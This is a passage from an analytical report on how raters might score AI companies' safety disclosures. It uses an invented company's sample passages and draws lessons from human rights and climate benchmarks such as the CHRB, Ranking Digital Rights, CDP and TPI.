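The index, which is the share of commitments that are vague, could work well for safety frameworks, because "we may pause development" would count as vague and "we will pause if the model scores above 40%" as specific. But a developer can improve its index by deleting vague commitments. If six of its ten commitments are vague, its index is 60%. Deleting three of the vague ones lowers the index to 43%, although the developer now promises less than before. A rater should therefore publish the number of specific commitments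 alongside the index.

### Two passages measured by hand

Suppose that Halden is considering two descriptions of how it tested its model for biological risk. This is the generic one:

> Halden takes biological risks very seriously. We conducted a rigorous evaluation of the model's biological capabilities with experts. The results did not indicate a significant increase in biological risk. We will continue to monitor these risks as our models improve.

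The specific one ends with the same sentence:

> In March 2026, Halden tested the model with 40 biology students in Leeds. Those using it completed 31% of a planning exercise, and the others completed 24%. Brightwater Labs independently checked the results for $60,000. We will continue to monitor these risks as our models improve.

Measuring boilerplate requires other companies' documents for comparison. Suppose there are ten other system cards. Six contain "a rigorous evaluation of", seven contain "a significant increase in", and seven contain "will continue to monitor". No other four-word sequence from Halden's passages appears in more than two of the cards. A sequence counts as boilerplate if it appears in at least 60% and at most 75% of the cards, which means six or seven cards when there is only one group of ten.

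In the generic passage, the last three sentences each contain one of these sequences. Those sentences have 12, 11 and 11 words, or 34 of the passage's 40. In the specific passage, only the last sentence contains one, and it has 11 of the passage's 50 words.

The generic passage has one specific detail, the name Halden. The specific passage has seven: March 2026, Halden, Leeds, 31%, 24%, Brightwater Labs and $60,000. Without common words, the passages are 23 and 29 words long, respectively.

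| | Generic passage | Specific passage |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 34 ÷ 40 = **85%** | 11 ÷ 50 = **22%** |
| Specificity | 1 ÷ 23 = **0.04** | 7 ÷ 29 = **0.24** |

Both measures put the passages in the right order, but each gives an odd result. The sentence "Halden takes biological risks very seriously" is as empty as any of the others, but it doesn't count as boilerplate because the other companies express the idea in different words. The number of students doesn't count towards specificity because a plain number isn't one of the seven kinds of detail, yet a reader needs it to judge whether the difference between 31% and 24% could be due to chance. Anyone measuring system cards should probably add plain numbers to the list, along with the names of tests and models.

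### Small collections of documents

The upper limit on common phrases means that Halden's boilerplate percentages can fall without any change to its text. If one more company wrote "will continue to monitor", eight of the ten cards would contain the phrase and the software would stop counting it as boilerplate. The generic passage's boilerplate would fall from 85% to 58%, and the specific passage's from 22% to zero.

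This matters less for Lang and Stice-Lawrence, who had thousands of reports from some countries, but METR lists only twelve safety frameworks. If a rater applied the same limits to those twelve as a single group, a phrase would count as boilerplate only if it appeared in exactly eight of them.

The limits would work better on the 80 summaries of training data that companies have published under the EU's AI Act. A phrase would count if it appeared in 48 to 59 of them. The upper limit would also exclude the headings of the official template, much as it excludes legally required text from annual reports. For safety frameworks, a rater could choose a lower minimum, such as four of the twelve, and then read the list of phrases to remove the harmless ones. That would bring back some human judgment, but only about the phrases, not each company.

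### When standard wording helps

Companies that describe their tests in the same way are easier to compare. If every system card contained the sentence "We gave the model ten attempts at each task", with only the number changing, readers could see which company allowed the most attempts. But software that counts shared phrases might flag all of those sentences as boilerplate.

In one check for this problem, Lang and Stice-Lawrence stopped counting sentences that contained informative numbers, and their conclusions stayed the same. They also treat similarity between reports as a merit when they measure it by comparing how often companies in the same industry use each word. This score is 1 if two reports use every word in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. After companies adopted the international accounting standards, their reports became more similar on this score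 and contained less boilerplate.

Similar wording is only helpful if the facts are similar too. Lang and Stice-Lawrence quote the American accounting standards board, which says that "like things must look alike and different things must look different". If one company let outside experts test its finished model for a month and another gave them an early version for two days, both could write that they had "worked with external experts", and the shared phrase would hide the difference that readers most need to know about.

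### False, irrelevant and added details

Neither measure depends on whether a statement is true. If Halden changed 31% to 3%, the specific passage would get the same scores, but it would suggest that the model made people worse at the exercise. Hope and colleagues assume that companies can withhold details but can't give misleading ones, which is a strong assumption for system cards because outsiders can't check most of their contents. Still, as Hope and colleagues point out, a specific statement is easier to verify later. For example, someone could ask Brightwater Labs whether it had checked the results, but would have no way to disprove that Halden takes risks seriously.

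Details can also influence readers in ways mostly unrelated to how serious a risk is. In the experiments in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, people read about either the causes or the consequences of a risk. When the text covered causes, more specific wording made people more willing to invest, because the risk felt more knowable. A detailed account of how someone could misuse a model might reassure readers in the same way, even if the company had done nothing to prevent the misuse.

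The easiest way to defeat the measures is to add irrelevant facts. Suppose that Halden adds this sentence to its generic passage:

> Halden's biology team met in Paris on 3 May and in Rome on 9 June.

The passage now has six details among 33 words, so its specificity rises from 0.04 to 0.18, most of the way to the specific passage's 0.24. Its boilerplate falls from 85% to 62% because the new sentence makes the passage longer, though readers still learn nothing about biological risk from it.

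A 2021 study by Cao and others found that companies adjust their wording when they expect algorithms to read it. Bingler and colleagues cite this finding, which is one reason they used a language model instead of a list of keywords. A language model might classify the meetings in Paris and Rome as irrelevant, which a program that counts names can't do. But it can be wrong about relevance, as the FMTI's AI agent sometimes was, and a company with access to the same model can keep rewriting a vague promise until the model classifies it as specific.

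## What human rights and climate rankings have found

Companies in older industries have had much longer to learn what raters reward than AI companies, which have had only a few years. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (CHRB) began ranking large companies in 2017, and CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, has collected companies' answers about greenhouse gas emissions since the early 2000s. In both fields, many companies learned to pass the easy items, and the raters had to decide how to respond.

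### The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit, runs the CHRB for five sectors with a high risk of abuses: food, clothing, extractives (such as mining and oil), electronics and cars. Its researchers compare what companies publish with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should find out how it might harm people, try to prevent the harm, and make amends when it fails.

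The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) has seven weighted areas. Each area contains indicators, and each indicator contains yes/no elements:

> **indicator score = elements met ÷ elements that apply**
>
> **total = the sum of each area's weight × the average score of its indicators**

One indicator covers what a company does about the risks it has found. This is how Larch, an invented clothing company, might score on its four elements:

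| Element | What Larch publishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describes how it deals with its main human rights risks in its own operations | A page on safety in its warehouses | Met |
| Describes how it deals with them in its supply chain | Nothing | Unmet |
| Gives an example of action on at least one main risk in the last three years | New fire doors in one warehouse | Met |
| Describes how it involves the people affected in deciding what to do | Nothing | Unmet |

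Larch earns 2.5 points, half of the 5 points out of 100 that the indicator was worth in 2026. The fire doors count as much as a programme that protected thousands of workers would. Larch's biggest risks are probably in its suppliers' factories, but it loses only one element for leaving them out.

The WBA is stricter about the wording of promises. A company passes if it "adheres to" a standard or has a policy that "complies with" it, but fails if its commitments are "consistent with" the standard or if it "strives to ensure" respect for it. This rule makes the scoring easier to repeat and excludes the hedging that SaferAI finds in AI companies' frameworks, but a company could pass by changing only two words.

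### Steps within an indicator

Until 2024, the WBA scored each indicator from 0 to 2. A company had to meet all the basic requirements, worth the first point, before it could earn anything for more advanced practices. Wikirate's *CHRB B.1.4.a Communication/dissemination of policy commitment(s)* explains that when an indicator had several requirements joined by "and", a company that met only some of them could get half a point.

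Suppose an indicator has two basic and two advanced requirements, and Larch meets one basic requirement and both advanced ones. Under the old rule, Larch would get half a point out of 2, or 25%. Under the current rule, it would get 75% for meeting three of the four requirements.

The old rule worked like the maturity scales engineers use. The WBA dropped it because users complained that the scoring was complicated and hard to reproduce, and because it wanted all its benchmarks to use one method. Both are good reasons, but a company can now earn points for describing how it evaluates its actions without first showing that it has taken any.

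### What the 2026 edition left out

The World Benchmarking Alliance announced in *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025) that it would score only five of the methodology's seven areas in 2026. It wanted to concentrate on indicators that investors care about and that overlap with its other benchmarks. It called the change a temporary response to "current operational realities".

The table compares the two sets of weights with how companies had scored by 2023, as reported in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024). That report compares each company's first assessment since 2018 with its latest, using 96 elements that had changed little.

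| Area | Full weight | Weight in 2026 | Requirements met by 2023 | Change since first assessment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 5% | 8% | 38% | +6 |
| Board accountability | 5% | 8% | 21% | +7 |
| Management systems and culture | 15% | 25% | 30% | +7 |
| Finding and dealing with risks | 15% | 25% | 25% | +4 |
| Complaints and remedies | 20% | 34% | 28% | +6 |
| Practices, such as paying a living wage | 20% | Not scored | 15% | +4 |
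| Response to serious allegations | 20% | Not scored | Not given | Not given |

The WBA labels the two missing areas "performance". Companies had scored worst in one of them, practices. A company with the average result in every area would score about 25% on the first six areas at their full weights and 28% on the five areas used in 2026, a rise of three points without any change in its conduct.

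The cuts also changed how much individual elements were worth. In the full method, a company earns about 0.6 of a point for having a way for its workers to complain. In 2026 it earned 4.25 points, because the WBA had removed half of the indicators on complaints and remedies, along with two other elements of the indicator on worker complaints. Giving an example of action on a human rights risk earned 1.25 points, less than a third as much, although a complaint mechanism was the easier item and 90% of companies had one by 2023.

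The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA)'s *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* ranked the oil company Eni first in 2026, with 94.4 points. Readers who see only the ranking would not know that the WBA left out two areas, including how companies respond to serious allegations. If it had scored both at their full weights, Eni's total could have been anywhere from about 57 to 97.

### Scoring the response to an allegation

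The CHRB's area on allegations depends less than its other areas on what companies choose to publish. Researchers look for reports of severe harm in the previous three years. They accept only sources covered by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that collects such reports, or by the UN human rights office's complaints mechanism.

The WBA sets a threshold for each kind of harm. A single accident counts if at least five people died or were seriously injured in the company's own operations, or at least ten at a supplier's, and someone alleges that the company or supplier neglected safety. Researchers don't decide whether the allegation is true. They score the company's response on three indicators:

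- whether it responded in public and covered each part of the allegation
- whether it talked to the people affected, identified the cause and changed its systems
- whether it provided a remedy that those people found satisfactory

A company doesn't have to meet the elements on remedies if it presents detailed evidence that the alleged harm didn't happen or that the company had no link to those responsible. This avoids punishing a company for refusing to compensate people it hasn't harmed.

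Companies with no qualifying allegation get the average of their scores in the other areas. Wikirate's *CHRB E.1. Public response to human rights violation incident 6* describes the same rule in an earlier version. The rule neither rewards nor penalises a company for having no allegations. This seems better than the approach of some of the FLI Index's reviewers, who counted a lack of allegations in a company's favour.

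But the rule has a strange consequence. Let *a* be a company's score in each of the other areas, assumed equal for simplicity, and *g* its score for responding to an allegation. Then:

> **total without an allegation = *a***
>
> **total with an allegation = 0.8*a* + 0.2*g***

An allegation therefore raises the total whenever *g* is greater than *a*. If Larch scores 20% on everything else and has no allegations, its total is 20. If it then faces an allegation over a fire at a supplier's factory and gets full marks for its response, its total rises to 36. A company that scores 70% on everything else and gets 50% for its response would drop from 70 to 66.

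This makes sense for measuring how companies deal with harm, but the total doesn't measure how much harm they cause. The WBA also averages the scores when a company faces several allegations, so a company with ten allegations gets the same result as a company with one if both respond equally well.

### Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores internet and telephone companies on free expression and privacy. Its current method, described in *Methods & Standards*, has 58 indicators, each divided into elements. A company gets 100 for full disclosure on an element, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, and RDR averages the results.

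One indicator covers how long a company keeps information about its users. Suppose, to simplify, that it has three elements, and an invented search company publishes the following:

- It gives a time limit for search records but not for location data. This is partial disclosure, so it gets 50.
- It promises to delete everything when a user closes an account, which gets 100.
- It doesn't mention how long deletion takes, which gets 0.

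The company's average is 50. It would also have scored 50 on the first element if it had given time limits for nine of ten kinds of data, or for only one.

RDR's researchers enter "no disclosure found" if they can't find an answer, and "no" if the company has published something on the subject but doesn't give users the information. Both answers score zero, but someone who reads the data can tell them apart. The FMTI's scores show only a 0 in both cases.

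RDR checks its scores thoroughly. One team of researchers gathers and scores the evidence, and another checks the facts. RDR's own staff settle any differences, compare the scores across companies, send them to the companies for comment, and compare them again before the final scoring. A company can change its score only by pointing to a public document, so it can't gain from describing an unpublished policy, which Google was able to do in the FLI Index.

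### CDP, the Transition Pathway Initiative and Climate Action 100+

Climate raters also begin with disclosure, but they have found three ways to stop companies from getting top marks for disclosure alone.

CDP sends companies a questionnaire each year on behalf of investors and customers, and grades the answers on four levels: disclosure (D), awareness (C), management (B) and leadership (A). Roughly, a company earns disclosure points by reporting its emissions, awareness points by assessing what climate change means for its business, management points by acting on that assessment, and leadership points by following best practice. The company must earn a set share of the points at one level, about 80% in recent years, before CDP scores it at the next. A company with an excellent emissions target therefore stays at D if it leaves too much of the questionnaire blank.

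CDP gives an F to companies that don't provide enough information, and explains that the grade isn't an assessment of how they treat the environment. An F in the FLI Index can mean either that a company didn't disclose its practices or that its practices are poor.

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), which investors set up in 2017 with researchers at the London School of Economics, publishes two separate results. For one of these, management quality, researchers answer yes/no questions, such as whether the company has set a target for reducing emissions. The questions are grouped into levels, and a company moves up only if the answer to every question on its current level is yes. A company that lacks one basic policy can therefore stay at a low level even if it has good answers to questions at higher levels.

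The other result, carbon performance, doesn't depend on policies. TPI calculates how much a company emits for each unit it produces:

> **emissions intensity = emissions ÷ output**

A hypothetical power company that emits 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to generate 20 million megawatt-hours has an emissions intensity of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. TPI uses the company's targets to project its future intensity, then compares this with the path the whole electricity sector would have to follow to limit global warming to a given temperature. A company can have a high management level and still be on course to cut its intensity far too slowly. TPI doesn't average the two results, so readers can see both.

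Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses the largest emitters to change, separates disclosure from conduct more explicitly. In one part of its benchmark, researchers from TPI's centre check what a company has disclosed, for example whether it has a long-term target and a plan to meet it. They answer detailed yes-or-no questions and combine the answers into a yes, a partial or a no for each indicator. In the other part, independent research groups assess whether the company's conduct fits its promises. For instance, InfluenceMap examines its lobbying and Carbon Tracker its investment plans.

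An oil company could do well for publishing a climate target and badly for lobbying against climate laws, and investors would see both results.

### Whether better scores go with better conduct

Researchers can test climate ratings because companies' emissions are measurable. In *Are Corporate Carbon Management Practices Reducing Corporate Carbon Emissions?*, Doda, Gennaioli and colleagues (2016) used companies' answers to CDP's questionnaire and found little compelling evidence that common management practices went with falling emissions.

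This is a serious problem for ratings that give points for management practices, because raters can't assume that setting a target or having a responsible manager will reduce emissions. The practices may still be useful, since a new policy might take years to affect emissions, and companies' emissions figures were inconsistent.

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (9%) missed their targets, while the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared without a reported outcome. A presence indicator for having a target would have given all 1,041 companies a point. Raters would have had to check again in 2020 to find out which companies had met their targets.

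Past misconduct may be better evidence of how a company will behave than good policies are. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) studied the environmental ratings of KLD, a firm that rated companies for investors. KLD listed each company's environmental concerns and strengths separately. Companies with more concerns later polluted slightly more and violated more environmental rules. The strengths did not predict either outcome. Although the effect of concerns was small, it supports the FLI panel's decision to give a lot of weight to how companies have behaved.

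A similar test of the CHRB is much harder to run because it would need a reliable count of each company's abuses. *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* points out that nobody publishes a yearly worldwide record of them. The allegations that the WBA collects are an imperfect substitute, because a famous company with critics in many countries will attract more reports than an obscure one that treats its workers just as badly.

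The closest evidence comes from *Big Profits, Big Harm?*, a study of 245 large listed companies from eight developing countries. The more a company outperformed others in its industry, the more likely it was to commit abuses. But among the top performers, this tendency appeared only in companies that had made little or no earlier commitment on human rights. This gives some support for counting commitments, which went with better conduct where the temptation to commit abuses seemed greatest. However, companies that make commitments may differ in other ways, and the study does not test the CHRB's scores.

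The WBA found that companies that improved their management systems also tended to improve in other areas, and that differences in how much they improved their systems account for 47% of the variation in their other improvements. It concludes that good systems drive wider progress. However, the same researchers judged both kinds of improvement from the same companies' documents. A company could improve on both by hiring someone to write a better human rights report, so the statistic doesn't show that conditions for workers got better.

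### What companies do after a rater scores them

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) provides better evidence that companies respond to ratings. Among several hundred companies rated by KLD, those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did, especially if they had low-cost ways to improve or belonged to heavily regulated industries. The ratings seem to have changed what companies did, not only what they wrote.

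On the CHRB, 64% of companies improved between their first and latest assessments up to 2023. About half of those that improved met at most 10% more of the requirements, and only 9% of all companies gained more than 20%. In 2026, 80% of the companies improved on their previous result. Some companies credit the benchmark. Fast Retailing, the clothing company that owns Uniqlo, had no process for finding human rights risks when the WBA began assessing it. By its third assessment it had nearly all the steps in place, and it told the WBA that benchmarks such as the CHRB had helped. Hershey wrote that it had looked for gaps in its policies partly by reading what raters had found missing.

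Companies that answered the WBA's questions also improved faster, and 90% of the fastest improvers had replied at least twice. Companies that investors had contacted through the Investor Alliance for Human Rights improved 15% faster than the others. Neither comparison shows what caused the improvement, since a company that already plans to change is more likely to reply.

The improvement was also much greater at the start of the process than at the end:

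| What the company does about human rights risks | First assessment | Latest assessment to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies them in its own operations | 30% | 42% |
| Works out which matter most | 32% | 32% |
| Acts on the main ones in its own operations | 16% | 18% |
| Acts on the main ones in its supply chain | 16% | 16% |

*The Need to Move From Process to Impact* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concluded from these results that "form eclipses function". The center's researchers were especially disappointed by how companies buy from their suppliers. A clothing brand may ban excessive overtime in its contracts, then place a large order at such short notice and such a low price that the factory can deliver only by breaking the ban.

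Complaints mechanisms followed the same pattern. The share of companies that opened them to people outside the company rose from 41% to 66%, but the share that published details such as how long a reply would take fell to 14%. Only 6% explained how they had involved users in designing or reviewing the mechanism. An AI company could likewise set up a channel for reporting safety concerns without explaining what happens to a report.

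Other benchmarks have also found that companies do better on policies than on practice. *Documenting Business Respect for Human Rights* (2020) found that 20 companies did fairly well on policies but averaged 3 points out of 12 for finding and dealing with risks. Sixteen of them got zero for tracking whether their actions worked. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) found that American food companies led on commitments and governance in the KnowTheChain benchmark on forced labour, but fell below the world average on purchasing and remedies.

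The WBA argues that companies can close the gap, citing 30 top performers that raised their score for responsible purchasing by 35 points in five years, to 72%. If 30 of the 181 companies assessed average 72% and the rest score zero, the overall average is 12%, which is the average the WBA reports. These 30 companies therefore account for almost all the points scored for responsible purchasing, and the WBA probably chose them because they had ended up with high scores. A group chosen this way will usually show a large improvement, so the example is weaker evidence than it looks, though it does show that a high score is possible.

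Laws may have had more effect than rankings on the later steps. In countries that require companies to look for human rights risks, 29% of companies acted on risks in their supply chains, up 11 percentage points. In other countries the share fell to 14%. The two groups moved in opposite directions, which isn't easily explained by the possibility that countries with such laws had more careful companies to begin with.

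### What the raters changed

By the time the WBA planned its 2026 edition, some items no longer distinguished companies well. Altiorem's *Corporate human rights benchmark investor guidance* reports that 78% of companies publicly commit to human rights, while 61% score below 20 out of 100. Human rights and climate raters have tried several remedies.

The WBA now checks all 2,000 companies on its list for basic steps, and uses the CHRB for about 100 that have already taken them. For 2026 it chose 105 companies from among the best performers in each sector. This lets researchers spend their time where they can learn more, but it makes averages for the selected group misleading. The law firm Foley Hoag noted that only three of the 98 companies in the 2017 edition scored above 60%. In 2026 the top ten all scored at least 79%, but the WBA had changed the companies, the scoring rule and the areas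 it scored.

**More weight on practice.** The WBA put more emphasis on companies' actual performance when it revised its method in 2021, and KnowTheChain has also shifted towards practice, because companies don't always act on their policies. KnowTheChain's high scorers now describe how they investigated problems and involved the workers affected. The CHRB's cuts in 2026 went the other way. The emphasis on practice is hard to keep up because the evidence takes longer to collect and check than a policy does, which makes it an obvious place to save money.

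Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has made its questions narrower. In its 2014 pilot, described in *Phase 1 Pilot Methodology*, RDR asked whether a company regularly assessed its effects on human rights, whether the process was comprehensive, and whether an outsider had checked it. RDR now has five separate indicators on such assessments, including one on algorithms and one on targeted advertising, so a company can no longer get credit for all five subjects with one general assessment. RDR had 31 indicators in its *2015 Indicators* and has 58 today. It attributes the growth mainly to changes in technology, not to companies having passed the old items.

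The Global Child Forum (2026), which rates companies on children's rights, gives a company 0 if it finds nothing on a subject, 5 if the company reports on human rights or sustainability in general, and 10 if the company reports on children. This is a simple way to give boilerplate less credit. A rater of AI companies could similarly give half credit for a general statement about testing and full credit for one about the model in question.

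TPI's management levels originally ran from 0 to 4. In 2023 it added Level 5, which covers how companies plan and carry out their move away from fossil fuels. Adding a level keeps the old ones comparable over time, whereas a rater that replaces its easy questions loses that comparison, as the FMTI did in 2025.

Until 2015, CDP gave each company a score out of 100 for disclosure and a separate letter for performance, so a company could get full marks for disclosure and a poor letter. In 2016 CDP merged the two into its present ladder, which is simpler to read but hides this kind of contrast. Climate Action 100+, by contrast, has kept disclosure and conduct separate from the start, and in 2023 it began to assess whether companies' emissions had fallen.

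The changes to AI ratings resemble some of those made to human rights and climate rankings. For example, the FMTI narrowed its questions by setting stricter standards for capabilities and reproducibility. But no AI rater yet publishes separate results for each company's disclosure and conduct, as Climate Action 100+ does.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Climate raters can measure harm in a single unit, which AI raters can't do. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from a cement works or a power station. Raters can therefore add up a company's emissions, track them for ten years and compare them with what climate scientists think the world can safely emit. These measurements allowed Doda and colleagues to find that good management practices might not be reducing emissions.

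Severe risk from AI has no common unit. A company can report that its model scored 40% on a test of virology knowledge, but nobody knows how many expected deaths this represents, or how to add it to a score for hacking. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried, as Meta's cyberattack tests showed. TPI can draw an emissions path for the electricity sector because climate models provide one, but AI companies have no agreed path that would keep the risk acceptable.

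Human rights are a closer comparison, because abuses are also varied, often hidden and hard to add up. But they happen often enough for journalists and unions to report them, and victims can sometimes describe what went wrong. The worst outcomes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened. The absence of a catastrophe at a company with a high grade is very weak evidence for the grade, since companies with low grades haven't had one either.

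A rater of AI companies could still borrow the CHRB's idea of scoring how a company responds to an allegation. For example, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required, a rater could have checked whether OpenAI answered each point, investigated and changed its procedures. But the CHRB's own rules would exclude this case, because the WBA considers only harm that has allegedly already happened, and the Midas Project alleged a broken promise. An AI version would need to accept allegations of broken promises and near misses, and set a threshold for how serious they must be.

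## Ratings that combine presence checks with graded judgment

A rater can combine a presence check with graded judgment in several ways. The differences are easiest to see on a single weak item, "Are risk thresholds disclosed?"

Suppose that Halden, the invented company, is choosing between two answers. The first is generic:

> Halden has defined risk thresholds for all its models. If a model reaches one, we take appropriate measures before release.

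The second is specific:

> Halden will not release a model if novices using it complete 40% or more of our exercise in planning a biological attack. We set this limit in January 2026, before testing began, and our safety director applies it.

A lenient scorer would give both answers the point, because both state that Halden has thresholds.

### A gate before the grade

One solution is to grade only the answers that pass a presence check. The item then has two stages:

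1. Does the company publish a measurable threshold and what it will do when a model reaches it?
2. If so, how likely is the threshold to stop the release of a dangerous model? Experts answer with a grade from A to F.

Halden's generic answer fails the first stage and gets no grade. The specific answer passes and experts might give it a C because Halden names a relevant test and a firm consequence but doesn't explain why the limit is 40%.

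The rater has to publish "failed" for a generic answer rather than leave a blank. Otherwise a company that expects a D could avoid it by staying vague.

The rater also has to set minimum scores before seeing any results. In *MERCI Cards* (2026), an AI system that writes reports scored 0.92 on average across several dimensions of quality. With a minimum of 0.80 on every dimension, it would have failed on two, comparison of methods and account of limitations. But the researchers had set no minimums in advance, and anyone who picks one afterwards can choose it to fit the result.

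The main weakness of a gate is that a small disagreement can have a large effect. *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a rating of AI agents that has pass/fail gates as well as levels. In 22 pairs of assessments, each done by two panels with different files of evidence, the panels agreed on the safety gate only 17 times. But when both panels rated the same capability, their ratings were almost never more than one level apart. More than half of the differences arose because one panel rated a capability and the other left it unassessed. A rater of AI companies should therefore expect many disputes about whether an answer contains enough to grade.

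### Two scores that stay apart

A rater can instead publish a disclosure score and a quality grade and never add them together, much as Climate Action 100+ separates disclosure from conduct. The item becomes:

- **Disclosure:** how many of four facts does the company publish (the test, the limit, what happens at the limit, and the reason for the limit)?
- **Quality:** how likely is the threshold to stop the release of a dangerous model? Experts give a grade from A to F, or "can't tell".

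The generic answer gets 0 of 4 and "can't tell". The specific answer gets 3 of 4 and perhaps a C.

"Can't tell" is fairer than an F to a company that publishes nothing, but a company with poor thresholds would also prefer it. Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters*, deals with this problem in an index of how much influence people affected by AI have over its development. He calculates each score three times, counting unknown items as zero, leaving them out, and counting them as full marks. He also publishes coverage, the share of items for which he found evidence. If coverage is the same in each part of the index, then:

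> **lowest score = coverage × score on the known items**
>
> **highest score = lowest score + (1 − coverage)**

In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 on the known items, with coverage of about 40%. Its full score could therefore be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73. Mushkani recommends that buyers who need to be cautious use the lowest possible score and set minimums for both the score and the coverage, so that a company can't gain by staying silent.

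Separate scores for presence and adequacy work only if readers look at both. A company can advertise only the higher one, and a journalist who wants a ranking can average them.

### A yes/no item that is hard to pass

The rater can also keep the yes/no scale but raise the standard for passing, as the FMTI did in 2025. The item might become: "Does the company publish a test for biological risk, the result at which it will act, and what it will then do?" The generic answer would get 0 and the specific one 1. Other risks, such as cyberattacks, would need their own items; otherwise a company could pass by setting a threshold only for its easiest risk.

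McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to word the items in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, so that a company couldn't satisfy them superficially. For example, they preferred to ask whether a report describes the expertise of the people who wrote a test's questions, rather than whether it describes how the company developed the test.

Mushkani similarly gives full credit only if a document identifies who makes the decision, what the process covers and what came of it. Halden's specific answer would not meet the last requirement until Halden added a result, such as that its latest model reached 31% and was released.

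However good the wording, a demanding yes/no item still gives a near miss the same 0 as silence.

### Levels tied to named evidence

A scale with several levels can give credit for a near miss. To keep it from becoming vague, each anchor should name the evidence that earns the level:

| Level | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| 0 | No measurable limit |
| 1 | A test and a limit |
| 2 | Also what it will do at the limit, and who decides |
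| 3 | Also when it set the limit, and why it chose that figure |

The generic answer is at level 0. The specific answer is at level 2 because Halden gives no reason for choosing 40%. It is much easier for a scorer to check for a reason than to decide, as SaferAI's scale requires, whether Halden has given "decent information".

Two studies from other fields suggest that written anchors help. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI models graded the seriousness of test items for AI-written clinical notes. Two models without a rubric agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two others, given definitions, worked examples and a procedure for deciding, reached 0.66. The graders and some of the items were different, so the anchors may not account for the whole improvement. But the second pair came from different model families,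 which would probably make agreement harder.

*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) rates 89 models that analyse data about places. Two people first rated 20 of the models and agreed about equally well on yes/no items and on levels. The statistic for levels gives some credit for near misses, so this doesn't show that levels are as easy to score as yes/no items. Most of their disagreements concerned the boundary between two levels of access, which they clarified before rating the rest. Any rater of AI companies could do the same with little effort.

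Anchors are less useful when experts disagree about principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts graded AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, partly because they had different views of what AI should do at all. Safety experts could similarly agree that Halden has published a limit but disagree about whether any such limit makes a release acceptable.

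These are the results for Halden's two answers, with the experts' grades as estimates:

| Design | Generic answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original yes/no item, scored leniently | 1 | 1 |
| Gate before the grade | Failed | Passed, C |
| Two separate scores | 0 of 4, can't tell | 3 of 4, C |
| Demanding yes/no item | 0 | 1 |
| Levels tied to evidence | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

All four designs separate the answers. But if Halden raised its limit from 40% to 95%, so that it would release a model that helped novices plan almost the whole attack, only the experts' grade would fall. The demanding yes/no item and the levels would give the same scores as before.

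### How STREAM scores a test report

STREAM is a working example of levels tied to evidence. It has 28 criteria: three on how a test relates to a real threat, nine on how the company built and graded the test, three on elicitation, three on the results, five on what to compare the results with, and five on interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. McCaslin and colleagues revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

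Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a longer list for the full point. These are four of them:

| Subject | Minimum (0.5) | Full credit (1) |
|---|---|---|
| What a score can show | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability | Also which scores would be, why, and whether the company chose them before the test |
| Elicitation | The methods used, such as prompts, repeated attempts and tools | The same in much more detail, including limits on computing time |
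| What would have changed the conclusion | The results or other evidence that would have changed it | Also whether the company registered this in advance, in public or with a credible outsider |
| Time to consider the results before release | Some statement about it | A rough figure, such as a number of days |

A report that has much of the longer list but lacks part of the minimum normally gets nothing. The requirement for the full point is less strict, because a report needs only "all or most" of the longer list. Halden's specific answer on what a score can show gives a limit and when it was set, but not why. If a scorer accepts that the answer meets the minimum, two of the three further details might earn either the half point or the full one.

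*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. For most of the tests, two people scored the report separately and then settled their differences with a third, occasionally by a vote. They sent the results to the companies for comment. These are some of the scores:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
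| OpenAI's o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The denominators vary because not every criterion applies to every test. A criterion counts the same whether it earned half a point or a full point, so the counts are more generous than STREAM's own scoring. The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, and the reports were among the most detailed at the time.

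Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had noted the last two omissions in his own analysis, so a checklist can reveal some of the same omissions as a critical expert.

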